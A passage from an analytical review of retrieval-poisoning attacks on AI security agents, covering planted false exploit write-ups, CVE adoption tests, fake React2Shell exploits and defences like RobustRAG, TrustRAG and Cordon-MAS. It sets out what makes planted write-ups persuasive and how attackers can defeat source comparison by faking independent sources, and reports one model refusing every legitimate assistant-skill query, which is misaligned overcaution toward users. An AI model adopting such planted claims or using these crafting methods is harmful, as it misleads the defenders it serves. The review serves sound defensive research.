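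Park and colleagues also don't state how many times they ran each combination of model and challenge. One adoption doesn't establish that a model always adopts the claim. If the model adopts it with probability p on each independent run, it does so n times in a row with probability pⁿ. The lowest p that still gives such a streak at least a 5% chance is

p = 0.05^(1/n).

For one run this is 5%, for five runs about 55%, and for 30 runs about 90%. A single adoption is therefore compatible with almost any underlying rate. The 23 results together are more informative, because even if each came from just one run, an average adoption rate below about 88% would make 23 out of 23 unlikely. The general effect on these nine challenges is probably real, but the result for any one challenge could be partly luck. Elsewhere the researchers give adoption rates as percentages, including one "~0%", which hints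 at repeated runs but doesn't show how many there were.

### Two false claims in the full pipeline

Retrieval was often not the main obstacle in the end-to-end tests. When the attack succeeded, the planted write-up ranked at or near the top of the search results. In failed attacks, the agent had often read the write-up but rejected it because the agent had stronger evidence. Park and colleagues recorded the ranks but don't publish them for each challenge. Withholding the correct write-ups would have made it easier for the planted one to rank high.

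In dh-75, the agent adopted the false claim about glibc in the full pipeline, as it had in the simpler tests. Nothing in the challenge's files directly contradicted the claim, because they don't include glibc's code. In dh-47, the agent also retrieved the planted write-up, but it rejected the claim after finding code in the challenge that contradicted it. The researchers don't identify that code. An application's source can't reveal how SQLite works internally, but it can show how the application opens and uses its database, which may be enough to rule out a claim about the log. This contrast between the two challenges is the basis of the Verification Boundary.

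The earlier experiments left open whether an agent with access to tools would check a retrieved claim, and the dh-75 result partly answers this. An agent with a Linux machine can test how glibc handles a hexadecimal address, although it would need the same version of glibc as the target to be sure. According to Park and colleagues, none of the agents attempted that sort of test on any of the claims that called for one. This is partly why the agent in dh-75 had no contradicting evidence.

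The dh-47 result is harder to interpret. The agent rejected the claim in the full pipeline, but Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini all adopted it in the comparison between model families. In a separate test of a defensive prompt, the researchers again list dh-47 at 100% adoption without the prompt. They class it there as a claim that the challenge's files can't settle, even though those files settled it in the full pipeline.

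Several explanations are possible. The agent could open files with its tools, so it may have found code that the simpler tests left out of the input. The researchers may have used different Claude generations, or revised the write-up between tests. Or the agent may accept the claim on some runs and reject it on others. Without the run counts, readers can't tell which explanation is right. If the tools made the difference, tests that hand the document directly to the model overstate the danger of claims that an agent can check by reading more code.

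### What made the write-ups persuasive

During pilot rounds, Park and colleagues noticed that the write-ups that worked often shared certain features. Many were first-person stories about solving the challenge. They included specific but invented measurements, and they often named the correct approach and then explained why it supposedly failed. They also supplied a complete alternative, so the agent had a plan to follow and less reason to keep looking. The researchers considered the choice of subject most important. The most effective false claims were about libraries, browsers and other outside components, because the agent would find those claims hardest to disprove.

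A planted write-up that names the correct approach and rejects it may be especially effective because honest write-ups also commonly describe dead ends, which saves later readers time. An agent that retrieves the planted write-up sees the right answer along with a reason to avoid it, which may be worse than never having seen it.

The researchers made these observations while writing and revising attacks, not in a controlled comparison. To measure the effect of the first-person story, for example, they would have needed to run the same false claim with and without it. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that style matters so much. It compared features of documents on disputed questions and found that style influenced models much less than a document's relevance to the question. The models it tested are old, but the result fits the emphasis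 on subject and on a complete alternative plan, both of which make a write-up more relevant to the agent's task.

Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, more systematically varied how convincing a false claim looked. They used a knowledge graph, a database that represents a company's software as functions and the connections between them. They added a record of a nonexistent function that supposedly cleaned user input before it reached a database. When the function had a suspicious name, none of the three models tested at this level trusted it. With a reasonable name but other warning signs, such as the wrong file type, the models trusted it in 15% to 32% of trials. With a conventional name and a reference to a well-known security organisation, all three trusted it every time.

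A competent imitation of a real write-up was enough, and more supporting detail couldn't raise the rate because it had already reached 100%. Content still mattered, since models accepted planted records that recommended openly insecure code in at most 20% of trials. They recognised the code as bad practice regardless of its source, but a false claim about glibc internals doesn't trigger that kind of recognition.

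Park and colleagues spent about 30 to 60 minutes on each write-up, or about 5.5 to 11 hours for all 11. That is little work for a document that can mislead many agents, but they are security researchers who could study the challenge and its correct solution beforehand. The estimate may also leave out the pilot rounds in which they learned what worked. An attacker who wants to mislead agents about a newly disclosed flaw has to understand it well enough to invent a believable obstacle, and has to do so before correct accounts appear. AI tools could reduce the work, since Confundo automates the production of planted texts for simpler questions.

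### Adopting a false claim and failing the task

Adopting a false claim doesn't always cause the agent to fail its task. The agent might try the bad approach, see that it doesn't work and return to the right one. It might also have failed without the planted write-up. Park and colleagues report no runs on the same challenges without the write-up, so their results don't show how many more flags the agent would have captured without the attack.

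Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, ran a similar experiment that included that comparison. They wrote 11 new web challenges and kept them unpublished, so no model could have seen a solution. Without any deception, six models captured 136 flags in 330 attempts, or 41%. Even GPT-5, the best of them, failed 23 of its 55 attempts. An agent that fails a challenge after reading a false write-up could therefore easily have failed without reading it.

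The researchers then added false cues to the challenges' own web pages, such as a pointer to a fake administration page or an example of a wrong flag format. They tested 14 cues one at a time, with five runs for each combination of model, challenge and cue. The most consistent effect was wasted effort, as agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more tokens of reasoning.

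The effect of visiting a decoy on success varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4 Flash visited a decoy in 57% of its runs and solved the challenge in 87% of those, compared with 85% of its other runs. GPT-OSS 120B visited decoys less often, in 47% of its runs, but solved only 28% of those, compared with 65% of the rest. The gap for GPT-OSS may overstate the harm, since an agent that is already struggling might be more likely to try a decoy. Still, knowing only whether an agent followed a false lead is not enough to predict the final result. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that robustness depends less on avoiding decoys than on leaving them. GPT-OSS spent about 14 steps on decoys, while the other two models spent about four.

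Their false cues were much weaker than a planted write-up. Most were a single line with no supporting argument, and a checking service told the agents whenever they submitted a wrong flag. An agent that pursues a nonexistent path gets similar feedback when its attempts fail, but one that dismisses a real flaw stops trying and gets none. That was the outcome in four of the nine challenges in the model comparison, and it is the outcome an agent is least likely to recover from by itself. In a CTF challenge, the agent at least knows there is a flag to find. An agent examining a company's software doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and "this can't be exploited" is often the correct conclusion.

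A yes-or-no score also depends on how the experimenter treats hesitation. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked nine models directly whether a fictitious input-cleaning function protected a program from an attack on its database. The models accepted the false record in all 269 completed trials. But six of the 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 included caveats, and a stricter rule that didn't count these as acceptances would have lowered its acceptance rate from 100% to 80%. When the researchers asked three of the models for an open-ended analysis of the program's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of those answers were hedged. An agent solving a CTF challenge also has an open-ended task, but it eventually has to choose a command to run, which leaves less room for hedging.

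The agent's design can also change the result. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false record when Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues pasted it into the input as ordinary text, but accepted it every time it obtained the record through a tool. Park and colleagues tested one agent design and expect their findings to carry over to others because no agent can refute what it can't observe. That is a reasonable argument about missing evidence, but GPT-5.1 reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Other agents could be more or less likely to accept write-ups than the one Park and colleagues tested.

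## Which false claims an agent can refute, tested on real vulnerabilities

The Verification Boundary sorts claims into three levels by the evidence an agent has for refuting them. Park and colleagues based it on contrasts like the one between the SQLite claim, which the agent could refute, and the glibc claim, which it couldn't. They then looked for the same pattern in 11 real vulnerabilities.

### The three levels

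The classification uses two bodies of evidence. S is the material about the target that the agent can inspect, such as source code and configuration files. K is what the model learned in training. The level of a claim c is

L(c; S, K) = L1, if verifiable(c, S);

L(c; S, K) = L2, if not verifiable(c, S) but assessable(c, K);

L(c; S, K) = L3, otherwise.

Here, verifiable(c, S) means the material is enough to confirm or refute the claim, and assessable(c, K) means the model's knowledge is enough to judge reliably whether the claim is plausible.

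Suppose a write-up falsely states that a web application removes dangerous characters from file names before opening the files. An agent with the application's source code can refute this by reading the relevant function. Park and colleagues place this claim at level 1, which they call code-verifiable.

At level 2, knowledge-verifiable, the files don't show whether a claim is true, but the model may have learned the answer in training. One such claim is that Java's built-in protections block Log4Shell, a famous 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j. A model trained on hundreds of accounts of successful attacks has good evidence against it.

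Level 3 (runtime-dependent) covers claims such as the one about how glibc interprets a hexadecimal address. The agent had no copy of glibc's code, and the model didn't reliably produce the correct answer.

A claim's level also depends on the agent. If the agent gets a copy of the right version of glibc, the same claim moves from level 3 to level 1. The formula covers only what an agent could check, so an agent that never opens the decisive file can still accept a level 1 claim.

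The formula doesn't include other retrieved documents, which Park and colleagues address separately through information monopoly. They report that the agents consistently adopted runtime-dependent claims under a full monopoly and adopted fewer under moderate competition, but they give no rates for the intermediate cases.

### Eleven real CVEs

The researchers wrote a false claim about each of 11 CVEs and gave the claims to Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the CVEs were old and well documented, and the other eight became public after the model's training cutoff. Each claim was about a protection that would supposedly hinder an attacker, so an agent that believed it might dismiss a real flaw.

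| Software | CVE | Subject of the false claim | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins | 2024-23897 | An invented function that cleans arguments | 0% |
| Log4j | 2021-44228 | Isolation of Java's lookup service | 0% |
| Spring | 2022-22965 | A guard on access to Java objects | 0% |
| Redis | 2025-49844 | A memory guard for Lua scripts | 0% |
| React | 2025-55182 | A request check in the Next.js framework | 100% |
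| SharePoint | 2025-53770 | A guard on incoming data objects | 100% |
| n8n | 2025-68613 | Isolation in the V8 JavaScript engine | 100% |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025-61882 | A component that authenticates requests | 100% |
| Windows Server Update Services | 2025-59287 | A safe handler for data objects | 100% |
| OpenSSL | 2025-15467 | Stack canaries, which detect memory overflows | 100% |
| Apache Tika | 2025-66516 | Hardening of the XML parser | 100% |

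The severity of the flaws doesn't explain the split. On the standard ten-point scale, the four flaws with 0% adoption are rated between 9.8 and 10, and the seven with 100% adoption are rated between 8.8 and 10.

Redis is the most informative case. An earlier model had adopted the false claim, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specifics of how Redis confines Lua scripts. A model that knows the affected component well can therefore reject a false claim about a new flaw without having read about that flaw.

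As with the challenges, Park and colleagues don't state how many runs produced each percentage. They also chose claims about the new flaws that the CVE description alone couldn't settle. That is a low bar, because the source code of React, n8n, OpenSSL and Tika is public. An agent with internet access could download Next.js, for example, and look for the alleged request check. The OpenSSL claim is harder to check, because whether a program has stack canaries depends on how someone compiled it, and the agent would need the copy installed on the target. So for some of the seven, "runtime-dependent" may describe the agent's limited material more than the claim itself.

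### What a better model changes

Let V(S) be the set of claims that the available material can settle, and A(K) the set that the model's knowledge can settle. The level 3 claims are those outside both sets:

Level 3 = all claims \ (V(S) ∪ A(K)).

A newer model usually knows more, so A(K) grows and level 3 shrinks. Park and colleagues use this to explain why Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had adopted. V(S) stays the same because the newer model works from the same files.

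K can't include facts about flaws discovered after training or about how a particular company has configured its servers. The training data of more recent models probably includes a lot about the seven flaws in the table, so those models might reject the false claims about them. But attackers can write about newer flaws, so repeating the test fairly on a current model would require a new set of CVEs.

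A better model could also enlarge S by testing the disputed behaviour, which no agent in the study tried. The researchers accept that agents with reliable ways to run such tests could settle some level 3 claims, so their argument that better models can't overcome level 3 holds only for agents limited to the material they are given.

### A fair test of the classification

The neat split in the table is weak evidence for the theory, which could hardly have failed this test, because Park and colleagues assigned the levels partly based on the adoption they observed. When Opus 4.6 rejected the Redis claim, they put the claim at level 2. Had the model adopted it, they would presumably have put it at level 3 with the others.

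The comparison between old and new flaws is sounder, because the date when a flaw became public doesn't depend on how the model behaved. Opus 4.6 rejected four claims in total, and these included all three about old flaws. If age and documentation made no difference, the probability of that happening by chance would be

C(4, 3) / C(11, 3) = 4 / 165 ≈ 2.4%.

This is reasonable evidence that models are better at resisting false claims about well-documented flaws, but it doesn't show why. The models might know the flaws, know the software, or find those three claims less convincing.

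In a fair test, people who hadn't seen any results would assign the levels in advance, using only a list of the files and tools available to the agent. At least two people would do this independently, to check whether the definitions are clear enough for them to agree. The researchers would measure K separately by asking the model about the component in a new session without the planted document. They would then run every case many times.

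The most convincing test would give the agent the same false write-up in two conditions that differ only in whether the agent also has a source file contradicting it. The theory predicts high adoption without the file and low adoption with it. If adoption stayed high in both conditions, the theory would be wrong, or at least incomplete, because the agent would have had the evidence and not used it. The test should also include true claims about the same components, because otherwise an agent that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

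### Models that know the truth and follow the document anyway

Level 2 assumes that a model with the right knowledge can use it to refute a false document. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on facts from school and undergraduate textbooks. They built 3,500 problems, each of which gave several worked examples that followed a false rule and then asked a question whose correct answer followed the real rule. The wording hinted that the false rule was, for example, somebody's personal theory.

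Each model's score is the number of times it gave the real answer, as a share of its answers that matched either rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55%, Kimi K3 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. These models almost certainly know most of the textbook facts, so ignorance can't explain such low scores. However, the test may exaggerate the problem, because a series of worked examples can look like a request to continue the pattern, and a security write-up usually doesn't.

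Li and colleagues compared model sizes within only one family, Qwen3, and the larger models were not safer. From the smallest model to one with 14 billion parameters, the ability to learn from examples rose from 45% to 72%, while the share of real answers fell from 28% to 24%. Removing the worked examples raised the share of real answers by about 30 percentage points on average, while removing the statement of the false rule raised it by 7.5. If this carries over to security, a false write-up that demonstrates its claim step by step may be more dangerous than one that only asserts it.

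Repetition can also make a model more likely to accept a false claim. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that exchanged messages about fabricated claims. The models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims when asked directly, but after repeated interaction they accepted between 34% and 96%, depending on the model. A team of security agents that pass findings to each other could have the same problem, and a test that questions each agent alone would miss it.

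Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They put false pages among the search results that 13 models used to recommend products and services. The attacks succeeded in 31.4% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash, 0.8% with GPT-5.4-mini and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That zero contrasts with the seven CVEs on which Opus 4.6, a Claude model of the same generation, adopted every false claim. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one difference fits the idea of information monopoly. The search agents received up to ten results at a time, and at most three of them came from the attacker, so the agents usually had pages the attacker did not control to rely on.

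### The false exploits for React2Shell

The React flaw in the CVE test, widely known as React2Shell, shows what an agent might have retrieved in the first days after a real disclosure. React is a popular library for building websites, and the flaw let an attacker run code on some servers that used it. Lachlan Davidson reported it to Meta on 29 November 2025, and React and the hosting company Vercel announced it with a patch on 3 December.

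Within a day, Davidson (2025) warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that many of the circulating "proofs of concept", code meant to demonstrate the flaw, were not genuine. The fake ones worked only if a website's developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions, which the real flaw didn't require and which would be unsafe even without React2Shell.

Someone who ran one of these programs against a vulnerable server would see it fail and might conclude that the server was safe. Davidson warned about this kind of false negative. The programs have the same effect as a planted write-up that leads an agent to dismiss a real flaw, although most of the people who posted them probably didn't intend this.

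Davidson estimates that a working exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after the disclosure, and Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirms that one was public by the afternoon of 4 December, US Eastern time. Before that, almost everything published was useless AI-generated code, according to Baines (2025) in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck, where Baines works, had approved 128 GitHub repositories with exploits for the flaw and blocked 127. Popularity would have been a poor way to find the approved ones, since 93 of them had at most one star.

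Attackers made the same mistake as defenders. The Record reported that Amazon's security staff saw many attackers using exploits that didn't work, and that one tried 116 times in about an hour.

Many documents about the flaw were available in those first 30 hours, so this was not an information monopoly in the strict sense. But none of the public exploits worked, and an agent that compared several would have found agreement among wrong sources. Some publications and vulnerability databases had also referred to the invalid code, which made it look better supported than it was. The deciding condition is the absence of a correct document, however many false ones the agent finds.

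React2Shell also complicates level 1. Analysts could read the public patch, but according to the security company Miggo, it ran to about 700 lines and combined the real fix with many unrelated changes. Researchers pursued code that looked suspicious but never led to a working attack. An agent could make the same error even with all the necessary evidence, and a false write-up that pointed to the wrong lines would make that more likely.

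### Faulty code and malicious code

React2Shell was an extreme case of a common problem. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck used to accept about 51% of the GitHub exploit repositories it reviewed, but has accepted about 45% in 2026. The most common reason for rejection is that a repository contains no exploit, and the second is that its code is an AI-generated fake. Peterson doubts that these fakes fool many people, but notes that many commercial security products import GitHub exploits without checking them. A security agent with an unfiltered feed would import the same material.

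Malicious code is rarer. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) collected 20,423 unique GitHub repositories with proofs of concept and searched them for warning signs, such as ready-made programs and built-in web addresses. An experienced analyst then checked a random sample and found that 33 of the 312 sampled repositories containing programs or web addresses were malicious, or about 10.5%. At that rate, an estimated 508 of all 4,839 such repositories are malicious, or 2.5% of the collection. The researchers call this a lower bound, partly because they left out other warning signs.

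The same group's earlier study produced a much higher figure. In that study, Bitdefender reported 4,893 of 47,313 repositories as malicious, or 10.3%. The later study removed duplicate repositories and checked automatic warnings by hand, which probably explains much of the difference. The scanning service VirusTotal flagged 101 of the 312 sampled repositories, about three times as many as the analyst confirmed.

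"Malicious" here means that the code attacks the person who runs it. This danger differs from a false claim, but an agent that runs exploits it finds online is exposed to both. Attackers still use malicious exploit code against security researchers. ThreatCluster's *ChocoPoC Malware Targets Cybersecurity Researchers via Trojanized GitHub Exploits* (2026) describes at least seven fake repositories that installed data-stealing software.

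The VulnCheck and SecurePoC figures come from different collections, but they suggest that an agent will come across far more worthless code than deliberately harmful code. Defences that look only for signs of an attacker will miss most of the worthless code.

### Asking the agent to mark unverified claims

Park and colleagues tested a simple defence called verification prompting, in which they instruct the agent to separate claims it can check against the available files from claims that depend on outside software or remain unverified. The five test challenges contained false claims about SQLite, glibc, redis-py, a page-template library and the Chrome browser. Adoption of the false claims fell from 100% to 0% in four challenges and to about 0% in the glibc challenge.

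The agent marked the claims as unsupported, without discovering that they were false, and went back to a plan based on the source code. This worked because it had the source code. The researchers report no test of the prompt on the seven CVEs, where the agent had much less to work from. They also don't report how many challenges the agent solved with the prompt, or whether it ignored true claims that it couldn't verify.

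A larger test found weaker effects. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, asked ten agents for product recommendations and planted pages about invented brands among 72,039 real pages. They presented the same false claims in three ways, using the same number of planted pages for each. The table shows how often an agent that had seen a planted page recommended the invented brand.

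| Model | Prompt | Bare assertion | Woven into a guide or review | With apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ordinary | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cautionary | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cautionary | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Ordinary | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Cautionary | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

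The cautionary prompt helped Kimi K3 and Claude a good deal but barely changed the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all ten agents, it raised the share of cases with a proper independent check from about 2% to 17%. In the other 83%, the agent had a search tool but didn't obtain independent evidence about the brand.

Agents that accept a false claim seem to seldom check it properly, but to usually recover when they do. In Bi and colleagues' tests with the cautionary prompt, an agent visibly accepted a claim and then checked it properly in only 23 cases, and it recovered in 17 of them. Although this group is small, the recovery rate is at odds with the paper's conclusion that checking rarely leads an agent to recover after it has accepted a false claim.

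The prompt also led agents to make 1.8 more tool calls per question on average and use about a quarter more tokens, and judges rated all ten agents' answers as less useful. With the cautionary prompt, turning on explicit reasoning reduced false recommendations in both models the researchers tested it on, from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8-27B.

Smaller models may not be able to follow such instructions at all. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examines three that could decline to answer. When they did answer after reading a misleading passage, they repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time and gave the correct one 4.3% of the time. An organisation that runs a small model on its own machines to keep its data private should not assume that a prompt tested on a leading model will protect it.

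### Comparing several sources

The other defence Park and colleagues tested was multi-source retrieval, in which the agent retrieves several documents and compares them. They report that it substantially reduced adoption when a correct document was available, but give no figures. It didn't help when no correct document existed.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports results from a similar situation, in which agents answered questions using only a shared memory. When the memory held one false statement and nothing to contradict it, the agents repeated it as fact in 97% to 99% of tests. When the memory also held a true statement, they gave only the false answer in 15% of tests, though they sometimes gave both. With three or more false statements and a single true one, the rate of giving only the false answer rose to 42%.

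An attacker who expects the agent to compare sources can therefore publish more of them. In their test with search results, Chen, Ren and colleagues found that repeating the same source had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but adding sources that appeared independent raised the attack's success rate from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. The model treated differences in appearance as a sign of independence, although the same attacker had written all the pages.

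Park and colleagues expect attackers to adapt in this way. They also suggest that an attacker could imitate a vendor's advisory, publish honest material for a while to build a reputation, or disguise an uncheckable claim as a comment on the target's code. They didn't test any of these.

### Refuting a claim and declining to act on it

An agent refutes a claim when it finds evidence that the claim is false. It declines to act on a claim when it doesn't know whether the claim is true and chooses a plan that doesn't depend on it. Park and colleagues count both as non-adoption, but the agent learns something about the target only in the first case.

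Testing an agent on true claims as well as false ones can show the difference. If T is the share of true claims that the agent acts on and F the share of false ones, its ability to tell them apart is

T − F.

An agent that accepts every claim (T = F = 1) or rejects every claim (T = F = 0) scores zero.

Chen, Ren and colleagues found almost exactly these two extremes when they asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for help with OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that lets users add new skills. In ten scenarios with genuine search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer every time and Claude never did. When the researchers added three false sources recommending an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini supplied the command to install it in all ten scenarios and Claude refused in all ten. Claude was far safer under attack, but in this test it was no better at distinguishing a real skill from a fake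 one. The test was small, and Claude's refusals may have been specific to OpenClaw, since it made no wrong rejections on three questions about a different assistant.

An agent that looks for vulnerabilities can often decline to rely on an unverified claim without much harm. If a write-up states that a library blocks an attack, the agent can treat this as unknown and keep testing, which wastes some time if the write-up was right. Declining is riskier during an attack. If an unverified report identifies an internet address as the attacker's, waiting for confirmation may let the attack spread, but acting at once may cut off a harmless service.

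Park and colleagues recommend that an agent look for more evidence or ask a person when its plan depends mainly on a claim it can't verify. They also consider limiting agents to trusted sources, which works for a flaw as well known as Log4Shell but removes the early reports that make an agent useful on a new one. Sometimes an agent can respond without relying on the disputed claim. In the first days of React2Shell, no public method could show with certainty whether a server was vulnerable, and Davidson advised anyone in doubt to install the patch.

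## Defences that vote, filter or isolate retrieved documents

These defences change what the model reads or how the system combines several documents into one answer, whereas verification prompting asks a model to be careful with a document it has already read. RobustRAG takes a vote across the documents, TrustRAG removes suspicious ones, and Cordon-MAS keeps the raw text away from the model that writes the answer. Their developers tested them on factual questions, so how well each result applies to security work depends on why the defence works.

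### A separate answer from each document

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one false passage can change how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by dividing the passages into groups, by default with one passage in each, and asking the model the same question once per group. A false passage can therefore corrupt only its own group's answer. If a group contains nothing relevant, the model should answer "I don't know".

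Combining the answers is harder, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. On multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG simply counts votes. On short-answer questions, it extracts keywords from each answer and counts a keyword only once per answer, so a planted passage gains nothing by repeating itself. A keyword survives if its count reaches

μ = min(α · n, β).

Here n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3 for short answers. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords alone.

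A second version suits longer texts. At each step, the model reads each passage separately and gives a probability to every possible next token. The defence adds up each token's probabilities across the passages and picks the token with the highest total. One passage can add at most 1 to any total, which limits its influence.

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no attacker could make the answer wrong. Take the simple vote, and suppose the attacker can plant at most k′ passages. If the honest passages give v₁ votes to the leading answer and v₂ to the runner-up, the leader is safe when

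v₁ − v₂ > k′.

The proof holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system and can write anything in the planted passages. But it assumes the useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that otherwise even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone.

RobustRAG's guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26% to 38% of short-answer ones when one of ten passages was planted. It covered none when five of the ten were planted. RobustRAG did better against actual attacks than against the worst case in the proof. Attacks with one planted passage succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% without the defence.

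### The same vote on an old flaw and a new one

Suppose an agent is checking whether a library's input check stops attackers from exploiting a well-known flaw. The retriever returns ten documents. Six correctly state that the flaw is exploitable, three don't address the question, and one planted document states that the check blocks the attack. The vote is 6 to 1 for "exploitable". The honest lead is 6 − 0 = 6, which is greater than k′ = 1, so the attacker couldn't have won by writing a better document. The keyword version gives the same result. With n = 7, the threshold is min(1.4, 3) = 1.4, so "blocked" is discarded because its count is only 1.

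Now suppose the flaw became public yesterday. Only three documents discuss it, and the attacker wrote two of them. The retriever still returns ten documents, but the other seven concern other flaws and produce "I don't know". "Blocked" wins 2 to 1. The honest lead is 1 and k′ is 2, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The wrong votes needn't come from an attacker, as the non-working React2Shell exploits show.

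The keyword version isn't much help here. With n = 3, the threshold is min(0.6, 3) = 0.6, so the filter keeps every keyword, true or false. The model then has to choose between "blocked" and "exploitable" from an alphabetical list that doesn't include the counts. At these settings, the filter removes nothing when five or fewer documents yield an answer, because α · n is then at most 1. A higher α would remove more keywords, both false and true.

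Voting suits playbooks even less. A company normally has one procedure for infected workstations, so there is no other document to compare it with. Even if there were several copies, an alphabetical list of keywords couldn't show whether to restart the workstation before or after copying its memory.

Answering from each document separately also fails when the evidence is spread over several documents. One document may list the vulnerable versions of a program and another the version the company runs, and neither alone shows whether the company is at risk. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) indicates how much accuracy can be lost. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text, RobustRAG reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 82% to 54% when nobody was attacking. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and voting on the answer to each.

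Estimates of RobustRAG's running time differ widely. Xiang and colleagues found that it took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, while Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times as long. RobustRAG can process the groups in parallel, but Zhou and colleagues may have run their 11 model calls per question one after another, which could explain the larger figure.

### Removing documents that look alike or contradict the model

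Zhou and colleagues' own defence, TrustRAG, targets attacks that plant several texts. Texts written for the same question and the same wrong answer tend to resemble each other, so their vectors lie close together. TrustRAG sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters with the K-means algorithm and treats an unusually tight cluster as suspicious. Before removing anything, it measures how many words the documents in that cluster share. Two planted texts usually share more words than a planted text and a genuine one, so this check keeps TrustRAG from discarding a genuine document that was grouped with a planted one.

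In the second stage, the model writes down what it knows about the question, compares this with the remaining documents, and sets aside those that conflict or are irrelevant. It then decides whether its own knowledge or the documents give the more reliable answer.

The table shows how often PoisonedRAG's planted texts produced the wrong answer on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model and five retrieved texts.

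| Defence | 1 of 5 planted | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 46% | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 50% | 2% | 3% | 19% | 6% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Clustering works well against two or more planted texts but poorly against one, because a single text has nothing to cluster with. The second stage has to handle that case, and it relies on what the model learned in training, as the last column shows. With all five texts planted, TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly, and those answers can only have come from the model. Llama 3.1 8B could answer 70% of these questions without any documents.

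A model's internal knowledge doesn't cover flaws discovered after its training. TrustRAG's second stage can therefore catch false claims at level 2 of the Verification Boundary (knowledge-verifiable), but it has no knowledge to check level 3 claims against. It could also reject a true report because the model's knowledge is out of date.

The clustering has a similar problem with legitimate documents. When a vendor publishes an advisory, many sites repeat it almost word for word, and those copies also form a tight cluster. A company's procedures for different types of laptop may be nearly identical too. The filter's effectiveness also depends on the clustering algorithm. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) describes RAGDefender, another filter that uses clustering. In one test on Natural Questions, attacks got past it 6% of the time on average with one clustering algorithm, 16% with K-means and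 44% with a third.

TrustRAG makes three model calls per question and takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

### Keeping raw text away from the final answer

A model may notice that its documents contradict each other and still give the planted answer. *Cordon-MAS* tested a prompt that told the model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information. Attack success fell only from 34% to 24%, and the model sometimes pointed out the contradiction in its reasoning before endorsing the false claim.

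The Cordon-MAS defence splits the work of answering a question among four agents. Only the Extractor reads the documents, which it turns into "claim cards", each with one factual statement and its source. The Auditor compares the cards and rejects risky claims. The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. The Synthesizer then writes the answer from the approved claims, without seeing the original text.

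This removes persuasive wording and makes it much harder for a hidden instruction to reach the last agent. It doesn't make a false claim true. "This library checks its input" fits on a card just as well as in a write-up, so the defence against false claims depends mainly on the Auditor. For each claim c, the Auditor calculates

R(c) = I(c) · (1 − S(c)),

and rejects the claim if R(c) is above 0.65. I(c) measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. S(c) is the support for the claim, meaning the share of claims on the same subject from other documents that agree with it.

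A lone false claim that changes the answer a great deal is easy to reject. If I = 0.8 and no other document agrees, then S = 0 and R = 0.8. Now suppose every claim about yesterday's flaw also has an influence of 0.8, with two false documents and one true one. One of the two other documents supports each false claim, so S = 0.5 and R = 0.4, and the Auditor accepts it. The true claim has no support, so R = 0.8 and the Auditor rejects it. The score would also count against the first honest report of a new flaw if other documents discussed the same software without confirming it.

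The main test used Confundo-style planted documents and 50 questions from each of five datasets. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% against ordinary RAG. In a separate test, removing the Auditor raised the success rate from 6% to 41%. However, the low rate in the main test is not very stable. On a dataset of scientific claims, it was 2.0% with one random seed and 26.5% with another.

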